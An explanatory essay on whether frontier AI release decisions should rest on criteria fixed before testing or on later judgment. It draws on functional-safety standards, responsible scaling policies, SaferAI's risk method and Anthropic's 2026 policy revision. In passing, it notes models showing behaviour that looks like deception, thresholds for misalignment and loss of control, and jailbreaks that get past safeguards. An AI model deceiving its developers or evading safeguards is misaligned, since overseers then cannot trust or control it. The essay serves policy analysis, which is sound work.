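# Fixed acceptance criteria or case-by-case judgment in frontier AI release decisions

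## What a release decision is and how functional safety sets pass criteria

A release decision is a developer's decision to make a trained AI model available, to outside users or its own staff, with a given set of safeguards. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, the hard part is assessing severe risks. The model could help someone make a biological weapon or mount a large cyberattack, or it could automate AI research.

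A developer deciding whether to release a model can use fixed criteria or holistic judgment. With fixed criteria, it writes down before testing the conditions that the evidence must meet for the risk to count as acceptable. With holistic judgment, it weighs the evidence as a whole after testing, with no prior rule for turning results into a verdict. Engineers who build safety systems for chemical plants, railways and cars have long worked with fixed criteria, so their practice is a natural comparison for AI developers.

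### Who decides, on what evidence, and with what outcomes

The company that built a model decides whether to release it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts American civil aviation, where the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, with frontier AI, where each developer applies its own thresholds. Developers publish these thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on testing for severe risks and what must follow from the results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such a framework. Nine state conditions under which they would halt a deployment, and eight state conditions for halting development. The best-known frameworks come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

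Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In version 2.2, which Anthropic has since replaced, each Capability Threshold had a set of Required Safeguards meant to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development.

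Google DeepMind builds its Frontier Safety Framework around Critical Capability Levels. To find them, it identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the smallest set of capabilities the model would need for each. Version 3.0 (2025) has levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

Senior people inside the company approve releases. Under the 2025 versions of these policies, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approved the deployment of models that had come too close to a threshold, and notified the board. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and reported to the leadership. At Google DeepMind, a governance body had to approve a safety case, a structured argument that the model is acceptably safe for a stated use. Much less is public about how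 companies decide to release models to their own staff. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the most advanced systems often go into internal use first, and they cite researchers who suspect that companies may largely lack internal rules for these decisions.

The evidence comes from several kinds of test, including automated question sets. In red-teaming, experts try to get dangerous help out of the model. In an uplift trial, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model. Anthropic's work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an example METR uses, combined uplift trials on novices with a public biology benchmark and tests of how far the model could automate acquiring a pathogen. Since a weak test makes a model look safer than it is, seven of the twelve companies also commit to drawing out the model's full capabilities when they test it. Developers then have to test the safeguards,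 and after release they can add incident reports and usage data.

In the process that Ziosi and colleagues adopt from established risk management, the developer compares a model's estimated risk with criteria it set at the planning stage. If the risk is acceptable, the developer can release the model. If not, it adds safeguards and reassesses the model, repeating this until the risk is acceptable or it gives up on the release. It may also have to recall a model that is already on the market. When it releases a model, the developer can widen access gradually, restrict access to approved users, or keep the model on its own servers so that nobody else holds the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model.

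### Thresholds, safeguards and the risk that remains

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework set one where a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from such an ability, such as misuse filters, access limits, monitoring and protection of the model's weights against theft.

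Safety engineers distinguish inherent risk, the risk before safeguards, from residual risk, the risk that remains after them. A capability threshold addresses only inherent risk, and does so indirectly. Ziosi and colleagues object that AI developers use capability as a proxy for risk, whereas older industries state the likelihood and severity of harm directly. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. The harm a capability leads to also depends on who tries to exploit it and what defences they face, and capability thresholds often omit both.

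Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what already exists, including rivals' models, so its size depends on the baseline. Some thresholds use a fixed baseline. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns the help a model gives compared with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's equivalent uses a world without generative AI. Some developers instead compare a model with their own previous one or with a competitor's, so the baseline rises with each release. If each release may add a tenth to the existing risk, ten releases that each add the full tenth multiply the risk by about 2.6, and all ten pass. Ziosi and colleagues worry that a shifting baseline can let absolute risk grow undetected across the industry.

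### From a hazard to a number

Functional safety engineers have dealt with the same quantities for decades, in a more tractable setting. The main international standard, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers safety systems that rely on electrical, electronic or programmable parts, such as emergency shutdowns, railway signalling and crane load limiters. IEC (2022) defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and functional safety as the part of it that depends on a system operating correctly in response to its inputs.

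The work starts with a hazard analysis, in which engineers identify what could go wrong and what a protective function must do about it. IEC's example is a pressure vessel that might rupture. To prevent that, a valve must open within 2 seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar. A risk assessment then determines how reliably the valve must do this. Engineers estimate how often the harm would occur without protection and require the safety function to reduce that risk to a tolerable level. IEC defines tolerable risk as the risk that is accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". Functional safety therefore also involves a value judgment, which is made before anyone builds the valve.

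The size of the gap determines the safety integrity level (SIL), of which there are four. A SIL 2 function must cut the risk by a factor of more than 100 and up to 1,000. If the function acts only when something goes wrong, it may fail between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 of the times it is needed. Each level up is ten times stricter. The valve in IEC's example needs SIL 2 with a risk reduction of 150, so it may fail about once in 150 demands. In another IEC example, a hazard would kill one person roughly every 10 years. A SIL 1 function with a risk reduction of 80 lowers that to one death in about 800 years by making the accident less frequent, not less deadly.

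HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, describes the same route from hazard to integrity level, with limits on the reliability an engineer may claim. For a system in continuous operation, nobody may claim a rate below one dangerous failure in a billion hours. A human operator responding to an alarm typically counts as failing one time in ten.

How engineers show that they have met the target depends on the kind of failure. Hardware wears out at random, at a rate that can be estimated. IEC 61511, the sister standard for the process industries, requires that the probability of failure on demand be no higher than the target in the safety requirements, and that engineers verify this by calculation (IEC, 2003). Where component failure rates come from past use, the experience must be long enough to support the claimed rate with at least 70% confidence. A software error is in the system from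 the first day and appears whenever the right conditions arise, so engineers cannot extrapolate from wear. They rely instead on prescribed development methods and on tests against expected behaviour.

Those tests are only as good as the requirements behind them. In an HSE study of 34 control-system incidents, whose results IEC reproduces, the primary cause was in the specification in 44% of cases and in some phase before the system entered service, including specification, in more than 60%. The sample is small, but a test whose pass mark comes from a mistaken specification will pass a system that does the wrong thing, however early the engineers set the pass mark.

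### Where the criteria have to come first

The table of contents of IEC 61508-1 (1998) places hazard analysis before the safety requirements, followed by the allocation of those requirements to particular systems, and then planning for validation, the final check that the system meets its requirements. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010* (2023), an industry guide for assessing software against the standard, calls for evidence that the developer determined the validation activity in advance. The plan must contain the pass and fail criteria, which for software include the input signals with their sequences and values, the expected outputs, and matters such as timing and memory use. It must also set out how the developer will evaluate the results, "particularly failures".

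An independent assessor then has to review and agree to the plan. The higher the stakes, the more independent the assessor must be, from a separate person at SIL 1 to a separate department at SIL 2 and a separate organisation at SIL 3 and 4. The plan has a revision number and is under configuration management, which engineers use to control and record changes to a document. This lets an outsider find out whether and when a criterion changed.

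ISO 26262 adapts this approach to road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe it is, how often drivers meet the situation and how well they could control it, and these ratings determine an integrity level from A to D. In BSI's *Road vehicles functional safety product development at the software level*, the steps run from the software safety requirements through design and coding to testing, and end with verification of those requirements. According to Siemens, which sells verification tools, the verification plans "set pass/fail criteria, as needed" and separate documents explain how to carry them out. DNV's *Automotive verification and validation support*, a certifier's description of its services, adds that the standard requires independent confirmation reviews. The sequence is the same as in IEC 61508, but the evidence is thinner because it comes from firms that sell help with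 compliance, and the words "as needed" leave some discretion.

### Three thousand trials without a failure

Suppose now that a safety function must fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3, and that an engineer wants to show this by testing alone, with 95% confidence. If the true failure probability were exactly 1 in 1,000, a single trial would succeed with probability 0.999, and n independent trials would all succeed with probability 0.999^n. The engineer needs enough trials that a clean run would be a surprise, with a probability of 5% or less:

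0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2

That makes 2,995 trials without a failure. If the true probability were higher than 1 in 1,000, a run without failures would be even less likely, so the result counts against every value above the limit. Three divided by the limit approximates the number of trials needed, giving 3,000 here and 450 for the valve's limit of 1 in 150, where the exact figure is 448. An engineer who wants to allow for one failure must plan about 4,740 trials from the start.

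The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the demands the system will meet in service. Three thousand repetitions under the same easy conditions provide an amount of evidence closer to that of one trial than of three thousand. With an AI model, some users will also search for requests that get past its safeguards, and a test without failures on ordinary requests puts no bound on how often they succeed.

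Suppose the engineer runs 3,000 trials and two fail. If the engineer wrote down beforehand a limit of 1 in 1,000 with no failures allowed, the system fails the test and goes back for redesign. But if the limit has not yet been set, someone can calculate that two failures in 3,000 trials are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure probability of up to about 1 in 475, and then propose a limit of 1 in 450, which the system meets.

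The figure of 1 in 475 is statistically sound, which makes it tempting to set the limit this way, but the new limit is no longer tied to the hazard. Suppose the dangerous situation arises once in ten years and kills one person whenever the protection fails. The old limit of 1 in 1,000 then meant one death in 10,000 years, and the new limit means one in 4,500. Nobody assessed that increase and judged it tolerable. The system also could not have been rejected under this approach, because six failures would have led to a limit of 1 in 250 and another pass.

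Choosing which results to report does more damage, because it also invalidates the statistics. A system with a failure rate exactly at the limit of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. If the engineer can report the best of five such runs, the chance rises to about 23%, and with fourteen runs it exceeds 50%. A less obvious form of this is to inspect each failure and exclude some as faults in the test equipment. Such exclusions are sometimes correct, which is why the plan should cover the treatment of failures before any occur, when nobody knows whether a given rule will help the system pass.

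### The five parts of a criterion

An acceptance criterion has five parts, each of which a developer can fix in advance or leave open. If engineers tested the valve by trial against its limit of 1 in 150, the parts might look like this.

| Part | Fixed in advance | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| What is measured | The probability that the valve fails to open within 2 seconds at 2.6 bar | The valve's "reliability", in a sense to be settled later |
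| Test procedure | 448 independent trials under service conditions, run by a separate department | Testers choose the number and the conditions as they go |
| Pass mark | No failures | Satisfactory performance |
| Consequence | After a failure the plant stays shut until engineers have redesigned and retested the valve | Managers take the result into account |
| Rule for amendment | Any change gets a new revision number and the assessor's agreement before the next test | The author may rewrite the plan at any time |

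Most of the disagreement about AI releases concerns only some of these parts, and the published frameworks also fix some parts more firmly than others. The second version of OpenAI's framework sets a firm consequence for reaching High, which is that the model can't be deployed until the safeguards are good enough. But the safeguards pass if they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and someone has to judge when they do. METR notes that xAI and the coding company Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, so their pass marks are closer to the valve's. However, xAI says it "may utilize" its thresholds and procedures, which makes the consequence less firm. Microsoft instead chose qualitative thresholds, citing the need for flexibility while the assessment of frontier AI is still young.

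The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI takes a middle course. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached, but they decide where to set the thresholds.

Fixing one part of a release criterion may achieve little if another part stays open. A numerical pass mark constrains a developer very little if the developer may choose the test afterwards, and a company can avoid a fixed consequence for crossing a threshold if it may raise the threshold when the results arrive. All twelve companies in METR's survey provide for updating their frameworks, as one would expect in a field that changes this fast. How far a framework constrains a company therefore depends heavily on who must approve changes and whether changes are allowed between a test result and the decision based on it.

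Functional safety also leaves room for judgement. According to the 61508 Association, the acceptance criteria in a software validation strategy may rest on objective factors, expert judgement, or both. On the standard's informal scale of rigour, testing with limited or no objective criteria can be enough at SIL 1 and 2. The standard recommends objective criteria where available at SIL 3, and the highest rigour available at SIL 4. Even at SIL 1, where passing may depend on an expert's opinion, the developer must write the plan before the test and an independent person must agree to it.

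## The argument for fixing criteria before testing

Writing the validation plan before the test protects the result from a safety engineer's own wish to see the system pass. AI developers have the same wish, with more money at stake. By the time a frontier model is ready for testing, the company has paid for the training run and its staff are working towards a launch. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) write in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies have "strong incentives to argue that risk estimates are acceptable *in hindsight*". Clinical researchers fix a trial's main outcome in advance to guard against the same temptation. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, published by the research organisation SaferAI, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose that developers do most of the risk work before the final training run, partly to keep it away from release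 deadlines.

The argument for fixing criteria before testing depends on developers giving delay more weight, relative to harm, once they learn that a model is dangerous. Suppose strict safeguards would delay a dangerous model by three months, and before training the developer puts the chance of a dangerous model at one in five. The expected delay from a rule requiring those safeguards is then 0.6 months, and it rises to three months once tests show that the model is dangerous. But the expected harm that the rule prevents also rises fivefold, so a developer that gave delay and harm the same weights throughout would make the same choice on both dates. The weights plausibly do shift, because the company bears the whole delay while most of the harm would fall on strangers, and because after testing the delay is definite while the harm is still an estimate that someone in the company can argue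 down.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, applies the same idea to the past. It argues that companies should act as if they had written their stopping rules in 2020, when behaviour that looks like deception would have seemed reason enough to pause, and that models have now met or nearly met every such trigger. People may well have grown used to things that would once have alarmed them. But the author chose the 2020 triggers knowing what models had since done, which writing rules in advance is supposed to prevent.

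### From responsible scaling to if-then commitments

The idea took shape for AI developers in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published by METR, then called ARC Evals. In an RSP, a developer states what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protective measures, and when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying models or scaling them up. METR asked for five components: limits (observations that would show further scaling to be unsafe); the protections needed; evaluation procedures that catch early warning signs; a response, including readiness to pause; and accountability.

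One of METR's examples is a model that could walk would-be terrorists through biology protocols. Its developer would have to prevent any user, inside or outside the company, from getting that help, and prevent anyone from stealing the weights. If it could not stop users from getting the help, it would not deploy the model, even internally. If it could not prevent theft, it would secure the weights as well as possible and develop no further models with such abilities until its security improved. For a model that could cause human extinction, METR thought adequate protection might require advances in basic science, and that an RSP might commit the developer to an indefinite pause. Anthropic had published its policy a week earlier. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic singled out its promise to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to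 follow its safety procedures.

Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on these ideas, generalized them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a position he later revised. An if-then commitment takes the form "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in ..." If necessary, the developer delays deployment or development until they are. Karnofsky calls X a tripwire. His example is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a better than 10% chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The developer may deploy such a model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get this advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that can't meet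 these conditions should not even keep the model.

Researchers cannot directly test whether a model has crossed this tripwire, because the test would involve building the weapon. They can instead set volunteers harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, or have a human expert play the part of a future model to find out where advice helps most. Evaluators usually use a less demanding method, giving the model a task strictly easier than the one they fear, such as answering questions on the relevant biology. A model that fails is unlikely to be able to stand in for an expert, but one that succeeds may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, under which the safeguards become compulsory when tests show that the tripwire is near. The buffer would cause false alarms, which also worried METR.

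An if-then commitment fixes the consequence more firmly than the other four parts of a criterion. It states the capability in words and leaves specialists to work out the tests and pass marks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), such commitments are now a key part of companies' frameworks. The newsletter Transformer pointed out that scholars of evidence-based AI policy had proposed much the same thing for governments, a blueprint that maps possible conditions to policy responses.

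### What outsiders, rivals and engineers get from a stated rule

An outsider who has a developer's rule and its test results can check the results against the rule. If the developer offers only its overall impression, the outsider needs all the evidence and comparable expertise to assess it, and even then can only disagree. *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, a forum post written just after Anthropic's policy appeared, lists "helping outsiders predict what labs will do" among the reasons to welcome responsible scaling policies (RSPs). A fixed rule also gives evaluators a specific target, because they have to find out whether a model is close to a particular tripwire rather than measure dangerous knowledge in general.

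The post also lists coordination as a reason, and Anthropic said at the outset that it would like every frontier developer to adopt such a policy. Rivals can copy a published threshold but not another company's judgment. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies start to compete on protections because they may build powerful models only with strong ones. He also expects people who disagree about the danger to accept the same rule, because those who think the danger is close expect the rule to constrain companies soon, while those who think it is remote expect the rule to require little beyond the tests.

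Rivals may not adopt the same rule, in which case it slows only the careful developers. METR and Karnofsky both allow an escape clause for this. Under METR's conditions, the developer must believe that the risk from others' scaling is unacceptably high and must have exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It must then tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it is invoking the clause and that its own scaling is no longer safe. Writing the exception down in advance makes it harder for a company to pass off an ordinary competitive release as an emergency, though the company still decides whether the conditions hold.

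Fixing criteria in advance gives engineers time to build safeguards. Strong protection against theft of model weights takes long to build, and a company that begins when a dangerous capability appears will finish too late. A company that has already committed to a threshold can forecast when its models will reach it and plan the work to finish by then. Campos and colleagues suggest using scaling laws, the regularities that relate a model's performance to its size and training compute, to predict which thresholds the next model will cross. Anthropic has said that its security, red-teaming and other safety teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have its next level of safeguards ready in time. By the company's own account, then, the rule changed its spending before any model had triggered it, and without an outside enforcer.

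### Stating the limit as risk

Capability thresholds are only a proxy for risk, so Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds, which define how much risk is acceptable by combining the likelihood of a harm with its severity. One such threshold might be a maximum increase, in percentage points, in the likelihood of criminals using a model to cause a given amount of economic damage. British nuclear power has similar limits. A yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Many industries require a risk between two such limits to be as low as reasonably practicable, which typically means reducing it until the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

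Risk thresholds express different dangers in the same units. Without them, a company's threshold for cyberattacks might permit far more expected harm than its threshold for biological weapons, and nobody would notice. Risk thresholds can also loosen a rule, since capability thresholds that ignore how likely the harm is can be too strict, as Koessler and colleagues observe. Because a risk threshold doesn't specify safeguards, engineers can choose better ones as they appear.

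Koessler and colleagues nevertheless recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds when deciding, and use risk thresholds to help set them. Estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, and a company that knows the limit has a reason to produce a low estimate, so the motivated reasoning may move from setting the limit to estimating the risk. Koessler and colleagues support fixing criteria in advance, but they think risk thresholds should inform release decisions without being the sole basis of a strict rule.

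### The SaferAI method, step by step

Campos and colleagues tie the decision more tightly to numbers. Their method starts with a risk tolerance, models how harm would come about, and uses that model to set two measurable thresholds. For example, suppose that criminals might use an AI model to attack hospital networks. This case and all the figures below are invented.

The developer commits to a risk tolerance of at most a 2% chance per year that its models enable an attack that closes hospitals across a region. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set this figure through a democratic process, as aviation regulators do, and that until then developers should publish their own and consult the public. The developer can divide the tolerance among risks. Here it allots 1% to direct attacks on hospital networks and the rest to other routes to the same harm.

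**Risk model.** Experts break the path to harm into steps and estimate each one. They expect 40 criminal groups a year to try to use the model. Full help from it would raise each group's chance of disabling a hospital network by 10 percentage points, and one such attack in 20 would spread across the region. Without safeguards, the model would add

40 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.2 regional closures a year,

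which is twenty times the budget. (For rare events, the expected number per year is close to the probability of at least one.)

A **key risk indicator (KRI)** is a measurable proxy for the risk, usually a capability. The developer needs to know when a model can give the full help that the experts had in mind. Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, a structured way to get a shared estimate from a panel of experts, to identify the tasks a model would have to master to raise the criminals' odds by that much. Suppose the panel chooses 50 intrusion tasks and a threshold of 30 solved. Unlike an ordinary benchmark score, this one is tied to an estimate of harm.

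The **key control indicator (KCI)** measures how well the safeguards work. To stay within 1%, the developer must cut the risk by a factor of twenty, so at most 5% of the groups may get the model's full help. By the same calculation as for the safety valve, 59 independent red-team attempts without a success would show this with 95% confidence. However, a thief who steals the weights can strip out the safeguards. If there is a 2% chance of a theft that gives all 40 groups full help for the year, only about 3% of the groups may get past the deployed model's safeguards, and the red team needs 99 attempts without a success.

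The result is an if-then rule. If a model solves 30 of the 50 tasks, no more than 3% of determined groups may get past its safeguards, and the yearly chance of theft must stay at or below 2%. If the developer can't meet these conditions, it pauses development until it can. The developer also keeps measuring both indicators during training and after release, while red teams without a fixed brief look for dangers that the risk model left out.

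Any two of the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold determine the third. Suppose the best available safeguards, leaving theft aside, still let 20% of the groups through. The developer can then accept only a model that raises each group's odds by at most 2.5 percentage points, since 40 × 0.20 × 0.025 × 0.05 = 0.01, and the experts must find the lower task score that matches that increase. Campos and colleagues expect developers to be in this position often, because few safeguards exist against the gravest risks and capability is the main thing a developer can still adjust.

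The method's weak point is its risk model. If 120 groups try rather than 40, the risk triples, but the AI model still passes the same tests. Campos and colleagues concede that present methods cannot rigorously demonstrate that a KCI threshold keeps risk below the tolerance. For models whose own behaviour might be dangerous, they also want positive evidence of safety, and they note that as of early 2025 nobody had demonstrated a process that gives strong guarantees for large language models. Still, the method gives critics a calculation they can redo. Someone who thinks 120 groups more likely can show how that changes the risk, which is difficult when a company reports only that it found the risk acceptable.

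### How close the companies come

Few developers have written down anything this specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), also from SaferAI, turned the method into 65 weighted criteria and scored twelve companies' frameworks from 0% to 100% on each. One researcher scored three of the four dimensions and another scored the fourth. Two more reviewed the results for consistency, and the team published its reasoning for all 780 scores. The totals run from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best provision found among the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, which the researchers call the "peer ceiling".

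| Dimension | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The highest score in risk analysis and evaluation, the dimension that contains tolerances and thresholds, is lower than in any other dimension. All twelve companies score below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and none states one as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what probability of it would be acceptable. No company gives a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them, which was the deciding number in the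 hospital example. Companies also score poorly on searching for previously unknown risks, where nine score zero, and on measures against loss of control over an AI system, where the median is 6%. Most do much better at describing how they decide whether to go ahead or stop, with ten of the twelve scoring 50% or more. They tend to specify who will decide and by what process, but not what level of risk would make them stop.

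The study has a built-in bias, since SaferAI wrote the scoring criteria, assigned the scores, and helped G42, which came third, write its framework. The researchers deliberately marked down phrases such as "we may consider", so a company that prefers judgment was bound to do badly. They scored documents rather than practice, and assessed whether a framework described a process, not how good the process was. For Anthropic, they used the superseded version 2.2. The scores are therefore good evidence of how far companies are from fixed criteria, but not evidence that companies closer to them release safer models. The peer ceiling weakens the claim that firmer commitments are impractical, because at least one company has already published each provision behind it. But publishing a provision is easier than keeping to it, and no company has adopted all of them.

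### Rules made in ignorance

A rule written before anyone understands the danger may be worse than no rule. It could stop harmless models, or it could test for the wrong thing and certify a dangerous one. Functional safety gives this worry some support, since many of the control-system failures in HSE's sample began with a faulty specification. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky accepts much of the premise. He says that many current evaluations and safeguards could look ill-conceived in another year or two, that the most important risks may be ones nobody has thought of, and that dangers that build up through many small incidents may be better handled by watching and reacting.

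He replies that a useful rule doesn't need perfect foresight. Strong security for model weights helps against many different threats, including some that nobody has described yet, so a company that builds it for a mistaken reason still benefits. He also asks people to treat the early commitments as "experimenting and prototyping". *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024), another Carnegie article, recommends releasing risk management practices early and iterating on them, as companies do with their products. Campos and colleagues add that a company without an explicit tolerance still sets one implicitly by choosing its safeguards, and most outsiders can't tell what it is.

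These replies work better for some parts of a criterion than for others. A company is unlikely to regret preparing safeguards early or stating its risk tolerance. But if it sets the danger threshold on a particular test too high, a dangerous model can score below it, and the fixed rule makes that result look more authoritative than an openly uncertain judgment would. A buffer reduces this risk if the test at least measures the right ability. Defenders of fixed criteria can fairly answer that a mistaken case-by-case judgment also reassures people, but mistaken criteria can still do harm.

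### Rules a company can rewrite

The other objection is that a company can later rewrite its criteria, and companies have revised their frameworks, sometimes removing commitments. METR anticipated this and included in its account of accountability that changes to an RSP should not happen "in a rushed or opaque way". When a company rewrites a rule, it has to publish the new version under its own name and anyone can compare it with the old one, which isn't possible when the company changes its mind in a meeting. Stelling and colleagues would add a change log with reasons, since outsiders otherwise struggle to tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards.

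This protection depends on precise wording. A company that has promised that no more than 3% of attackers will get past its safeguards must change the text to accept 10%, whereas one that has promised to reduce risk "sufficiently" can accept 10% without changing it. The low scores for measurable thresholds therefore matter for this objection too, because most of the twelve companies could loosen their practice considerably without revising their documents.

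The proposal's advocates never thought that voluntary rules would be enough. METR edited its text a month after publication to make clear that such rules were no substitute for regulation. Karnofsky wrote that nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that regulators should hold developers to stricter rules than the developers would choose for themselves. He imagined companies trying out commitments for a year or two, followed by industry standards and outside audits, and then by regulation based on what had proved practical. On that view, a company's power to rewrite its rules is tolerable during the trial period, when the rules still need improvement, but becomes a serious defect if the later stages do not follow.

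## The argument for judgment at the time of the decision

Karnofsky had hoped that regulation would follow the voluntary rules, but in February 2026 he judged that governments had not come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause under stated conditions. By then he worked at Anthropic, where he had led the rewrite of the company's policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect that month, drops the commitment to stop whenever the company cannot reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, and commits it to publishing its risk assessment and explaining why it went ahead.

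Karnofsky attributes the change mainly to flaws in the original design. A binding commitment makes the wrong thing harder to do later if the company has foreseen the future correctly, but makes the right thing harder if it has not. Karnofsky says he always knew this, but experience persuaded him that good binding commitments are harder to write than he had thought. He wants the most risk reduction for a given commercial burden. He thinks a demanding measure that helps little breeds resentment of safety work and leads staff to follow the letter of the rule and forget its purpose.

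### What the old requirements did inside Anthropic

Karnofsky credits the old policy with one fairly clear success. It made Anthropic's models more resistant to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, when users seek help with chemical or biological weapons. This took work from many teams, who had to build filters into the product, keep them cheap, deal with annoyed customers and decide on requests for exemptions. A public goal gave people with other priorities a reason to cooperate. Even so, he is unsure that the result was worth the effort.

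Karnofsky is more critical of the security requirement, which led Anthropic to concentrate on preventing theft of model weights, especially by limiting how much data can leave its systems. He worries that this drew effort away from many small, unglamorous fixes that protect against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about whether the requirement covered skilled insiders with authorized access to the weights. The next level of protection was so far out of reach that they could only try projects that were unlikely to succeed or continue with ordinary improvements. He concludes that a target drives work when it is ambitious but achievable, and that the old targets were based on what would make the risk low, whether or not anyone could meet them.

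Much of this counts against badly chosen requirements, and a company could choose better ones and still set them in advance. Anthropic could have set a standard for broad security, for example. The evidence is also one insider's impression of how colleagues would otherwise have spent their time.

The thresholds caused a different problem. METR's escape clause assumed that a company would recognize an immediate danger and announce it. He now describes a grey zone between being unable to show that a risk is low and being able to convince others that it is high. Anthropic entered this zone in May 2025, when it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections against misuse and theft because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic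 (2026) also admitted in February that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automating AI research took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

This uncertainty matters more when a finding has serious consequences. Karnofsky understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers once models crossed the next thresholds. Anthropic's leaders thought models were reasonably likely to cross them within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to provide that protection in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting models so severely that the effect would be similar. He therefore felt great pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

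This pressure can arise even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose evaluators put the chance that a model has crossed a threshold at 45%, and the company treats anything above 50% as a crossing. A few debatable scoring choices then decide whether the company loses a year, and everyone who wants the release has a reason to contest them. If the only consequence is a paragraph in a published report, the evaluators can more easily write what they believe, but the paragraph would not stop the release. In the newsletter posts *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) relays a critic's retort that if a company can't trust itself to measure accurately when a pause depends on the answer, its self-governance has failed. Another remedy would be to keep the consequence and have somebody else do the measuring.

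### The cost of stopping alone

Anthropic gives a different official reason, a collective action problem. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Mowshowitz).

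Supporters of a pause reply that it might move governments to act, because a warning that hurts the company giving it is credible. Karnofsky expects the opposite in the present political climate. A company in the grey zone could not show others the danger, so it would look alarmist, while its rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. He compares this to a contest in which the leader is the most credible player to propose a draw. He can imagine circumstances that would justify pausing alone, but he doubts he could write them down in advance, because they depend on the politics of the moment and on what evidence would persuade whom.

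The argument is weakest in assuming that Anthropic is more careful than whoever would overtake it, since every developer can believe that about itself. The old policy also didn't require Anthropic to fall behind a reckless rival, because it allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous threshold first without equivalent protection. Mowshowitz objects that the new policy allows Anthropic to be the first to cross such a threshold.

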